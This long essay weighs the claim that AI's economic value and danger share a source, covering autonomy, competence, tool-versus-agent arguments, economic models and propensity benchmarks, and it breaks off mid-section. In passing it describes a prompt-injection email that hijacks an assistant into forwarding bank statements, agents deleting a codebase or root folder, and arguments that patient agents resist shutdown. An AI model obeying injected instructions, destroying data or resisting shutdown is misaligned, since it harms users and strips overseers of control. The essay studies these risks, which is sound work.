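# Why AI's economic value and its danger rise from the same capabilities

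## What the claim says and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions towards a goal over many steps. An agent that can repair a company's software unsupervised can also damage it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025.

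Many people who worry about AI see a general pattern in such cases, which is that the same traits make AI both worth deploying and dangerous. This is the common-source claim. If it is true, nobody can simply have the benefits without the hazards, and clear signs of danger will tend to appear just when stopping has become expensive. For a single program the claim is close to a truism, since permission to change files is usually permission to delete them. To apply it to AI as a whole, we need to specify which traits matter and what counts as value and as danger.

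### Autonomy, generality and competence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI at "human level". Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, finds that phrase close to useless because people differ enormously in what they can do, and AI already far exceeds them at some tasks while lagging at others. Aguirre, a physicist, instead defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence.

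Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. Generality is the range of tasks one system can do. Aguirre uses "intelligence" to mean competence at cognitive tasks. Competence is the better word because it covers reliability as well as cleverness. Reliability matters most on long jobs. Aguirre points out that a 20-step task needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed half the time.

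A robotic lawn mower has a lot of autonomy but very little competence or generality. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and competence, but it could only drive. A general agent that could maintain a firm's servers, answer its customers and negotiate its contracts without sign-off would have all three. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, only humans did. By July 2026, Casper and colleagues reported that leading AI systems had become more autonomous, competent and general, and that criminals were using them more.

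Aguirre suspects that many people who talk about AGI, whether about its potential value or its dangers, are tacitly picturing this triple intersection. This is a brief version of the common-source claim. Casper and colleagues adopt the same diagram and add that risks generally increase with each trait and that systems with all three are the hardest to control.

The diagram is tidier than the world in two respects. Autonomy is not really a trait of a model. The same model carries different risks when it answers single questions and when engineers wire it into a loop of planning, action and feedback, which is why *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats autonomy as a property of the whole deployment. The axes are also not independent. Aguirre concedes in a note that pushing very hard on one trait tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build an extremely general and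 capable system that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous one. This bears on the usual alternative to agents, tool AI, which in the strict sense only answers or advises and leaves every action to people. (Aguirre uses "Tool AI" more loosely, for any system that stays outside the triple intersection and under human control, including some that act on their own.)

### Economic value and danger

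Economic value is what users gain from a system. Researchers can't observe that gain directly, so they measure what users pay or how much paid work the system can do. But the price leaves out anything more that users would have been willing to pay, and a test of paid work doesn't show whether any firm would trust the system to do it.

Some definitions of AGI already include economic value. Leaked documents reportedly showed that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI. The glossary in Casper and colleagues ties the term both to high autonomy and to doing most economically valuable remote work as well as humans. A definition like that one links value to autonomy by definition, so a real test of the common-source claim has to measure value and danger separately.

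Danger here means expected serious harm, which is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Its two main sources are misuse, which is harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of AI, and loss of control, which is harm from a system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot readily correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves "loss of control" for more extreme cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and it treats today's unintended behaviour as a separate problem of reliability. The deleted codebase is a borderline case under the broader definition used here, because the deletion was an ordinary mistake if the company could restore everything from a backup the next morning.

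The same capability can lead to harm through either misuse or loss of control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists capabilities such as cyberoffence and deception that may cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems (systems whose goals conflict with what people intended) or plain failure. But the three traits matter to different degrees on each route. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs an AI that gives competent advice, but it doesn't have to be autonomous because the person can act on the advice. Aguirre accepts this, and would put an expert virology system in a higher regulatory tier "even if narrow and passive". The triple intersection is therefore mainly an account of loss of control, and it fits misuse less well. Nor does it cover every accident. Casper and colleagues call the self-driving car's loss-of-control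 risk negligible, but the car could still run somebody over.

### Danger as a product

For a given kind of harm, danger breaks down into factors that multiply:

**danger per use = access × capability × propensity × missing safeguards × size of the harm**

Access is the share of uses in which the system has the tools and permissions that the harm requires. Capability is the share of those uses in which it could complete the harmful act. Propensity is how often it does something harmful when it can. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the harm from a system without replacing the system, and the fourth factor is the share of harmful acts that safeguards fail to stop. Multiplying these four factors by the number of uses gives the total number of harmful acts that get past safeguards.

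As an example with invented figures, suppose a maintenance agent handles 10,000 jobs a year, and the harm in question is switching off the company's security monitoring to finish a job. The agent has access to the live systems in 20% of jobs, or 2,000, and is competent enough to switch off the monitoring in half of those, or 1,000. On average, it does so in one of those 1,000 jobs. Reviewers catch nine in ten cases, so the company should expect 0.1 uncaught incidents a year, or one a decade.

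Now the company installs a better model that could get around the monitoring every time. With everything else fixed, expected incidents double to 0.2. If the company also halves the number of jobs with live access, they fall back to 0.1, and if the new model also misbehaves half as often as the old one, they fall to 0.05. If the agent has no live access, expected incidents are zero however capable it is. Greater capability therefore raises danger only when the other factors don't fall enough to offset it.

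Much recent work on loss of control treats capability as one of several conditions for it. Bengio and colleagues name three that would all have to hold: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) focuses on the deployment environment. It proposes reducing risk by declining some high-stakes deployments and limiting a system's resources and permissions to what the task strictly needs, without reducing its capability. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, traces a set of incidents to access that let agents send emails, execute code and modify databases. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score models by multiplying similar factors. Across 13 models, they found that capability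 alone could not explain the differences in risk.

A defender of the common-source claim can reasonably reply that the factors do not move independently. People give a system more access as it becomes more competent. Aguirre observes that general AI stayed tool-like largely because it was not yet good enough for anyone to entrust it with complex actions. Competence can also weaken safeguards, since the capabilities that Bengio and colleagues list as relevant to loss of control include deception and the evasion of oversight. They also note that deployers may come under pressure to skimp on limits to access and permissions when those limits are costly. If greater capability reliably raises the other factors, the arithmetic above is correct but not very reassuring. I think most of the real disagreement is over whether the other factors follow capability by some kind of necessity, or only through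 habit and commercial convenience.

Some harms do not fit the product well. When a firm replaces its clerks with software, nobody has misused the software, and it has done what its operators wanted. The value and the harm are nearly the same event, which different people experience differently. Bengio and colleagues write that labour-market risks and productivity gains "often stem from the same AI applications". In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre argues that safeguards inside a model will do nothing about such harms, because the harms come from permitted uses that profit the provider.

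### Three versions of the claim

People who assert the common-source claim do not all assert the same thing, and evidence that sinks one version can leave another untouched.

On the **strong version**, no system can have the value without the danger. AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, is a counterexample to the literal claim. It is highly competent in one domain but lacks autonomy and generality, and Casper and colleagues judge it easy to control. A defender can narrow the claim to the value that only competence, autonomy and generality together provide, such as doing a whole job in place of a person. This is fair if the defender says in advance which value counts. Otherwise they could dismiss any safe and useful system as not the valuable kind. Strong evidence against the narrower claim would be an agent that does a wide range of paid work on its own and whose danger stays low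 in real use, including when people attack it.

The **statistical version** is that value and danger usually rise together. A single exception such as AlphaFold doesn't refute it, just as one healthy smoker doesn't refute the link between smoking and disease. Data from many systems or successive releases would count against it if the more valuable systems were no more dangerous than the rest. Such data are easy to misread. Total danger grows with the number of uses, and people use valuable products more, so some of the association reflects usage rather than autonomy or competence. A company with a best-selling model can also afford better safeguards, which could hide a real common source of value and danger. A careful study would measure danger per use, both with and without safeguards.

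The **timing version** says that warning signs and the stopping cost arrive together, so that by the time the evidence is good, stopping is expensive. A warning sign is an observation that should raise a careful observer's estimate of serious harm. The stopping cost is what people lose by halting AI: forgone output, the expense of switching, and investment they must write off. Aguirre describes one way this could happen, in which an AI assistant gives good advice, its owner defers to it a little more each month, and eventually the systems running things are no easier to turn off than oil companies or the internet. The stopping cost may even begin before release, because a developer who has spent heavily on a system will feel enormous pressure to use it. Evidence against the timing version would be clear warnings that came while a technology's stopping cost was still low, or a widely used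 system that its users could drop without much loss.

The timing version can hold even if the strong version is false. Wide deployment might produce both the incidents that serve as warnings and the dependence that makes stopping hard, whatever the system's traits. The timing version can also fail while the statistical version holds, if laboratory tests expose a danger before anyone relies on the product. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Their dilemma depends on how slowly evidence accumulates, and the timing version adds that stopping gets harder while policymakers wait.

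### Where the idea comes from and who relies on it

The first half of the claim, that people could lose control of machines, is as old as computing, and Bengio and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The second half, that the danger comes from what people would pay for, appears in an essay in Skeptic magazine, whose author then thought the necessary breakthroughs might be 15, 50 or more years away. The essay argues that if designers get a machine's goals subtly wrong, the general problem-solving ability that makes it "a uniquely valuable ally" may also make it "a uniquely risky adversary". It adds that the better a system is at making decisions, the more its owner gains by letting it make them without people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also attributes the move from tools to agents to economic incentives, but adds that agency is risky only in combination with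 other capabilities.

The claim now supports different conclusions. Aguirre wants governments to prevent full AGI by capping computing power and imposing strict liability (responsibility for harm without proof of fault) on systems that combine all three traits. Systems that verifiably lack at least one trait would face lighter rules. This programme depends on the statistical version being true near the triple intersection. It also depends on the strong version being false elsewhere, because Aguirre promises that tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on a review in which risks to safety, privacy and security grow with a system's level of agency, as do potential benefits such as assistance and efficiency.

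European legislators have written something like the statistical version into law. *Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act says systemic risks should be understood to increase "with model capabilities and model reach", and reach, roughly the number of people who use a model, is close to a measure of commercial success. The recital also names autonomy and access to tools, and the fuller text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds release strategies and the potential to remove guardrails, so the drafters had more than capability in mind. *Recital 111* more directly attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities" and uses that to justify a method for identifying the models that carry them.

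Some people rely on the claim without arguing for it. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for users. A security team had flagged one developer's agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a machine. Because they lacked mature controls, the developers often reduced risk by limiting their agents' autonomy and the complexity of their goals, even though both made the products useful.

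## Autonomy: what is gained and what is lost when AI acts without approval

When IBM's developers limited their agents' autonomy, they gave up some usefulness for safety. People have debated since at least 2012 whether this trade is necessary. Some argue that AI can do most of its good as an adviser, so people lose little by keeping the final decision. Others argue that most of the loss comes from waiting for a person to decide, and that this loss grows as AI improves.

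### The case for tools

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) argued for AI that advises people rather than acting on its own. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend giving to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

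Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can take or ignore. An agent would start with the same calculation, working out which action scores highest on some measure given a fixed set of data. It would then carry out that action, whereas a tool would only display the action and its likely consequences. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the execution can leave the execution out. Karnofsky thought practically all software allowed this, and that tools should therefore be the default picture of AGI. Such a tool has no goal that deceiving its user would serve, so he expected it to be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent.

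The observation about software is weaker than it seems, because people mostly notice the programs that prompt them for input. A car's engine controller, for example, adjusts the fuel mixture without the driver's input. Karnofsky also conceded that where a tool needs to gather more data, people could let it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. This rule is sensible, but following it gradually removes human approval.

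### Why people stop approving

The independent researcher known as Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The economic half of the reply starts with the claim that people would rather buy results than advice. Drivers would rather arrive without driving than receive excellent directions, and investors would rather have the profit than a stock tip that is good for a few microseconds.

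Waiting for approval also slows the AI down. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process left unimproved limits how much faster the whole can get. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process.

Human approval reduces risk by less as agents become more reliable, as an example with invented figures shows. An agent has a task of 40 steps, each with a 1% chance of error. A person who approves every step spends three minutes on each, or two hours in total, and catches 90% of the errors. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one uncaught error in the task is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, without approval and 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%, with it. For an agent that makes a tenth as many errors, the same two hours of review would lower the chance from about 4% to about 0.4%.

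| Agent | Approval | Chance of at least one uncaught error | Time spent approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent (1% error per step) | None | 33% | None |
| First agent | Every step | 3.9% | 2 hours |
| Better agent (0.1% error per step) | None | 3.9% | None |
| Better agent | Every step | 0.4% | 2 hours |

With the first agent, two hours of approval lower the chance of failure by 29 percentage points, so preventing one failed task takes about seven hours of a person's time. With the better agent, the same two hours lower it by only 3.5 points, so preventing one failure takes about 57 hours. If a failed task takes a working day to fix, it makes sense to approve every step of the first agent's work but not the better agent's. The better agent on its own is exactly as reliable as the first one under full supervision, so a manager who switches to it and drops approval can fairly say that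 quality hasn't fallen.

But the number of tasks is unlikely to stay the same. Someone who spends eight hours a day on approvals can handle four tasks, and at a failure rate of 3.9%, one fails about every six days. Without approvals, the firm might run 100 tasks a day, and about four would fail. That is 25 times as many failures, even though the danger per task is unchanged.

Reviewers probably also get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer. Someone checking the better agent would see one error in every 1,000 steps, or one every 50 hours. If boredom cut the share of errors they caught from 90% to 50%, preventing one failure would take about 100 hours of review.

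Gwern describes how the human role shrank in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. People now mainly prepare openings.

Chess is a good case for removing people from decisions, because a program's superiority is easy to measure and a blunder loses only one game. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* describes a much less favourable case from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the alarm was false only by comparing separate warning systems. When the stakes are that high, spending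 57 hours on review to prevent one error is worthwhile.

One compromise is to require approval only for steps that are hard to undo. If four of the 40 steps qualify, approving them takes 12 minutes and lowers the first agent's chance of an uncaught error in them from 3.9% to 0.4%. Firms therefore have an option between tools and agents, since they can drop nine approvals in ten and keep the ones that matter most. But someone has to identify the dangerous steps beforehand, and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* warns that operations that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways.

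### Whether agents also learn better

Gwern also argues that agents will not only act faster but also give better answers. A system that can choose what to look at, which examples to learn from and how long to compute will get more out of the same resources than one that can't. For the same reason, trials that can stop once the data are clear often need only a fraction of the sample that a fixed-size trial needs. Gwern adds a short proof that agents can't be worse. An agent that only communicates is a tool, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is pointless. If agents are much better, a firm that sticks to tools gets worse advice as well as slower work.

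The proof doesn't show that the gap is large. Most of the actions on Gwern's list also happen inside the computer. An AI can focus on part of an image, pick its next training example or adjust its learning rate without permission to send an email or move money. A developer can get those gains and still have a person approve any action that affects the outside world. The learning argument is therefore a good reason to expect agency in training and computation, but a much weaker reason to expect people to stop requiring approval.

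Another view is that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. Nearly all the computation used to train a model like GPT-3.5 went into predicting text from a fixed body of data, and comparatively little into turning the resulting predictor into a chatbot. On this view, large passive models supply most of the intelligence, and the agent is a light layer on top. How well this describes newer models depends on how much of their training consists of practice at acting. Even where it is right, it offers little reassurance about danger, because the agent layer is the part with access to the email account. It also means that anyone who has the tool can turn it into an agent with little extra computation.

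A tool's advice may also favor giving it autonomy. *Tools want to become agents* makes the argument, which its author considers fairly weak, that a planner looking for the best way to use its owner's resources has to count itself among them. The best plan may then be to let the planner act. The owner can decline, but would be rejecting the option the tool rates best.

### Incentives to build planners

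Carlsmith (2021) makes a more cautious case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, one that does not depend on anyone preferring agents. Carlsmith asks whether developers will have strong incentives to build systems that combine advanced capabilities with agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans towards an objective, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining power over people.

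Neither property is the same as autonomy. By Carlsmith's definition, a system that can only answer questions may still be an agentic planner, even if a person approves everything it does. This challenges Karnofsky's assumption that a system without the execution step also has no goal.

Carlsmith uses "incentive" broadly and illustrates it with tables. If people will pay well for tables and flammable wood is the only material, or the cheapest, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay more for tables that don't burn. Similarly, developers could have an incentive to build dangerous AI planners even if everyone only wants the work done.

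Carlsmith gives most weight to the usefulness of planning. Selling a product or running an experiment involves predicting the results of different actions and choosing among them, and AI that can't do this will be unable to do a lot of valuable work. Even a system that only makes forecasts might benefit from planning which data to gather. Companies have since behaved much as this argument predicts. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, collects 2025 announcements in which OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google promoted agents, and attributes the trend to user demand and investor enthusiasm. It also links agency to task length, arguing that longer tasks need more initiative.

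The available techniques may also favour systems that plan. Many useful jobs have little training data, and the most efficient way to automate them may be to train one system that learns new tasks quickly and then tune it for each job. Developers who train a model on huge collections of internet text will also find it hard to keep the model ignorant of its own situation. Finally, a system optimised hard enough to predict text might start making plans internally as a by-product, and its designers might be unable to tell.

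Carlsmith acknowledges several reasons why a good deal of the economy might run on AI that doesn't plan. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, at least at the level AI had reached by 2021. Specialised systems may suit a factory better than general ones, and they have less need to plan. People have also often wrongly predicted that a machine would need the abilities humans use for the same job. Self-driving cars, for example, work with little big-picture understanding. Carlsmith would find it "a substantial source of comfort" if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

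Splitting a job among several AI systems might avoid the need for any one of them to be a planner, but together they would still act as one. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term strategy this way. One system proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another divides the chosen plan into tasks. A person could take over one of these parts, such as the legal and ethical check, but would become the bottleneck as the other parts got faster. The firm would then face the same choice as the manager with the 40-step task.

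### What the autonomy is worth

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the value of unsupervised work. It tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The researchers obtained most of the projects from freelancers who had already done the work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200. Each agent received the original brief and files and had to produce the finished product. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's version. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

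In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Few clients would leave a whole project to an agent that succeeds one time in 40, but one that succeeds two times in five could be worth using, at least for a client who can tell good work from bad.

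Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to a client and work that evaluators couldn't easily judge on a web platform, such as back-end programming, so the index doesn't represent all remote work. Someone also inspects every finished project, so the automation rate reflects what agents can do when nobody approves their steps but somebody checks the result. Checking only the result suits an architectural drawing, which can't hurt anyone before the client has looked at it. It is much less suitable for an agent with access to live systems, which can do damage before there is a finished product to check.

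For the economy as a whole there are only models. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares two imaginary economies for the research organisation RAND. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI can also replace them, and firms can add AI workers by buying computing power. The two worlds produce their output as follows:

**Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)**

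**Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α)**

Here Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. The exponent α, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, is capital's share of output. Each agent is worth ω human workers, where ω ranges from 1 to 10. The human population grows by only 0.5 to 0.7% a year in both worlds, but N can grow as fast as firms buy computing power. Similarly, in research, a tool makes each researcher 10 to 90% more productive, while agents add to the number of researchers.

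Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain quantities. Annual growth averaged 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, compared with 1.8% in an economy without AI. By 2045 Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's. A minority of extreme runs pull that average up. Median growth in Agent World was 4.6%, and an economy growing at that rate for 20 years ends up only about 1.65 times as large as one growing at 2.0%. In about 2% of the runs Tool World grew faster, because the agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

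The direction of the result is not very informative because, as Sytsma acknowledges, the model defines Tool World as an economy limited by slow human population growth. The model also assumes that agents are safe and substitute perfectly for people, and that the transition causes no disruption. It therefore estimates the gain from autonomy if nothing goes wrong, and can't show whether danger rises with that gain.

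Using the model, Sytsma roughly estimates that Tool World would need extra benefits, such as greater safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for the growth it forgoes by 2045. The figure depends on the planner's attitude to risk. If the difference in growth persists after 2045, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP. These are large sums, but anyone who sees a real chance of human extinction could easily value the added safety at more.

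In Agent World, growth improved only slightly where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, and the largest gains came when their share passed 90%. If real economies behaved like this, partial automation would bring only a small part of the reward, and the pressure to remove people would grow as automation spread. But this pattern depends on highly speculative assumptions about how agents do research.

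### What useful access exposes

The access that makes an agent useful can also make it vulnerable. An assistant that handles someone's email has to read private data, such as old messages and the calendar. It also has to read new messages from other people and send replies.

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can't always tell them apart. An attacker can therefore send an email asking the assistant to forward the latest bank statement. If the assistant treats the email as an instruction, it finds the statement and sends it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* calls this "hijacking". It can happen without the attacker breaking into anything or the assistant having a harmful goal.

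Removing any one of the three kinds of access stops this attack, but it also takes away part of the service. Without the calendar, the assistant can't say when its owner is free, and without incoming messages, it has nothing to answer. If it can't send messages, it can only draft replies, which makes it a tool in Karnofsky's sense. The owner could instead approve each outgoing message, but that would take time, as with the 40-step task. For an email assistant, the common-source claim is close to literally true, because an attacker needs the same combination of access that the assistant needs to do its job.

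Many jobs don't need the full combination. An agent that summarises public web pages may have nothing private to leak, and one that searches a firm's own records may never need to contact an outsider. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* reported in 2025 that technology companies had held back agents that could make purchases on their own, because an agent able to spend from a bank account could empty it.

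### Benefits and risks by level of autonomy

That paper, by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, divides systems into five levels by how much the model controls what a program does. An appendix lists the benefits and risks at each level for 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and truthfulness. The table below summarizes the levels and the entries for assistance and safety.

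| Level | What the model determines | Benefit for assistance | Risk to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Automates repetitive tasks while a person supervises | Clear limits and full human oversight |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | Sends tasks to suitable tools | Narrow, contained risks |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Handles complicated uses of tools | Tools may interact in harmful ways |
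| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | Manages whole workflows | Nobody can predict all the interactions |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Automates complex processes completely | No limit on harmful actions |

Risk rises with autonomy for nine of the 14 values. It may or may not rise for the other five, which include assistance and efficiency. This gives limited support to the statistical version of the common-source claim, because Mitchell and colleagues based their judgements on product descriptions, industry surveys, news articles and earlier research, and did not count incidents at each level of autonomy. The main text and the appendix also classify two values, equity and humanlikeness, differently.

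Mitchell and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit" and that people should stick to semi-autonomous systems. This is hard to reconcile with their own table, which lists the complete automation of complex processes as a benefit of the top level. If RAND's model is even roughly right, most of the economic value comes from such automation. Their better argument is that full autonomy removes a safeguard. At the four lower levels, developers decide which code an agent can run, so they can block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code may find a way to communicate that they did not foresee.

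The levels also leave out approval and access. A multi-step agent might wait for permission before every step or never ask for it. The table places any system that writes and runs new code at the top, although the text limits this to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints". Without that limit, a programming agent in a sealed test environment would rank as more dangerous than a multi-step agent with the password to a bank account.

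## Competence: why better performance can mean fewer failures and higher stakes

Sorting systems by autonomy also ignores how well they do their work. More competence ought to make AI safer, since an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes will destroy a tenth as many databases if it does the same work. But some people think that any system able to finish long, difficult projects will behave as if it had goals, and that these may not be the goals people intended, so competence would raise its propensity to misbehave. Others point out that people give better systems more consequential work, so total harm can grow even as the system misbehaves less often. So far, there is much stronger evidence that competence raises the stakes than that it brings bad goals.

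### Whether long tasks require wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2023 that competence at long tasks and goal-like behaviour come together. Language models were then poor at long projects, such as large engineering jobs, and they didn't seem to want anything. Soares said these two observations were more or less the same fact, in reply to people who had concluded that those who predicted goal-driven AI should change their minds.

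Long projects run into obstacles that nobody foresees, such as a supplier going bankrupt or an experiment giving a baffling result. A planner can't prepare for all of them in advance, because a plan that covered every possible surprise would be impossibly large. Even in chess, a program can't list all its moves before the game. It has to see each reply before it works out its next move. A system that reliably finishes long projects therefore has to notice when events have pushed it off course and find another way to the same goal.

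Soares calls this steering "wanting", a word he uses only to describe what the system does, with no claim about its feelings. A chess program wants to win in this sense because it moves the game towards checkmate whatever its opponent tries. Soares considers it close to a contradiction for an AI to succeed at long projects without showing more of this behaviour.

The argument leaves open what the AI will want. Soares thinks a system could do well in training while pursuing a goal other than the one its developers intended. If so, it may treat people who later try to correct it as another obstacle to get around.

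Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, thinks Soares overstates the link. Suppose a system is good at answering "Which action would get the most X?" If someone connects it to the controls and keeps asking, the combined system will steer around obstacles towards X, so by Soares's definition it wants X. But the user can ask about Y instead, and the original system will help with Y just as well. The case for worrying about AI depends on people being unable to choose or test what a system is after, which isn't part of Soares's definition. Christiano thinks the argument is persuasive mostly because it switches between these two meanings of "want".

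Christiano also expects more powerful systems to want things in the worrying sense, but for a different reason. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many different situations is likely to end up pursuing reward itself, or something that usually comes with it. This tendency would grow with general competence rather than with task length, and every new model would provide some evidence about it.

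Christiano also asked for an example of a task an AI could not do until it wanted things, since the theory is hard to test without one. The nearest thing to an answer was a test Soares had proposed elsewhere, of whether a model trained only on text from before 1990 could reinvent certain later ideas about choosing goals for superintelligent machines. That would test original insight, but it wouldn't show whether an AI can run a six-month project without goals of its own, so Christiano's question remains mostly unanswered.

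The training method may matter more than the length of the task. A developer could train an AI on six-month projects by rewarding only the final result. This is very slow, since each lesson takes six months, and it gives the AI a reason to get that result by any means. Alternatively, a person could rate each hour of work by how promising it looks. This gives the AI a reason to do work that looks good to the rater, which is a less alarming goal. But the AI might be worse at the job, and nobody in the 2023 exchange could say by how much.

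### Instrumental goals and the price of patience

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any long project, so agents with very different final goals might all seek them. An agent whose job is to keep a shop profitable for a year will fail if someone turns it off in March, so it has a reason to avoid being turned off even if it feels no fear.

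The philosopher Elliott Thornley made part of this idea precise in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), which examines whether an agent can pursue goals competently, shut down when someone presses a button, and never try to influence whether anyone presses it. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they must give something up to do so. One theorem shows that patience makes agents less willing to be shut down, because the more weight an agent gives to later outcomes, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button.

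A much simpler calculation than Thornley's shows the basic reason. Suppose an agent gains one unit of value from each day's work and values each day at a fraction δ of the day before. If someone plans to switch it off tonight, the agent stands to lose:

**δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ)**

If δ is 0.5, the loss is one unit, so the agent would give up at most one day's work to stay on. At 0.9 it would give up to nine days' work, and at 0.99 up to 99. But an agent with a δ of 0.5 would be no use on a long project. It would value a result ten days away at about a thousandth of the same result today, so it would hardly ever do groundwork. At 0.99, the distant result keeps about 90% of its value, which makes the agent useful on long projects, but the same patience makes it willing to give up much more work to stay on.

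This is probably the purest form of the common-source claim, but it applies only to agents with stable preferences about how the future goes. An agent that cares only about its current task has no preferences about what happens afterward, and a language model that gets its goal from a prompt may have no settled preferences about its own future. Thornley presents the theorems as a guide for designers, who can look for a condition of the theorems that an agent could be built to violate. One of Thornley's proposals is to train agents that prefer better results among runs of the same length but have no preference between longer and shorter runs.

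### How long the tasks have become

AI can now do much longer tasks than it could in 2023. The usual measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. For an 80% success rate, the horizon was only about 15 minutes.

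By June 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (two versions of one model with different safeguards), includes METR's conclusions. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR couldn't use the results to put an upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

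AI models have kept getting more competent since then. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that testers of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had used the model to convert the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 30 hours, into a form that a computer can check.

If models develop worrying goals as they become able to do longer tasks, the models of 2026 should show more signs of such goals than earlier models did. Researchers have looked for these signs by giving many models the same opportunity to misbehave and comparing the results, by studying how models fail as tasks get longer, and by examining one very capable model in detail.

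### Whether more capable models misbehave more

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure propensity separately from capability. They gave each model a task and two tools, either of which could supposedly complete it. One was safe. The other was harmful, and the instructions warned against using it and described the damage it would do. The safe tool then returned error messages whenever the model used it correctly. The model could keep trying, give up or use the harmful tool.

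This is close to a direct test of the behaviour Soares describes, because it shows how far the model will go to get around an obstacle. The researchers then added pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of money or the promise of more autonomy. They combined 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure to make 5,874 tasks, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy themselves.

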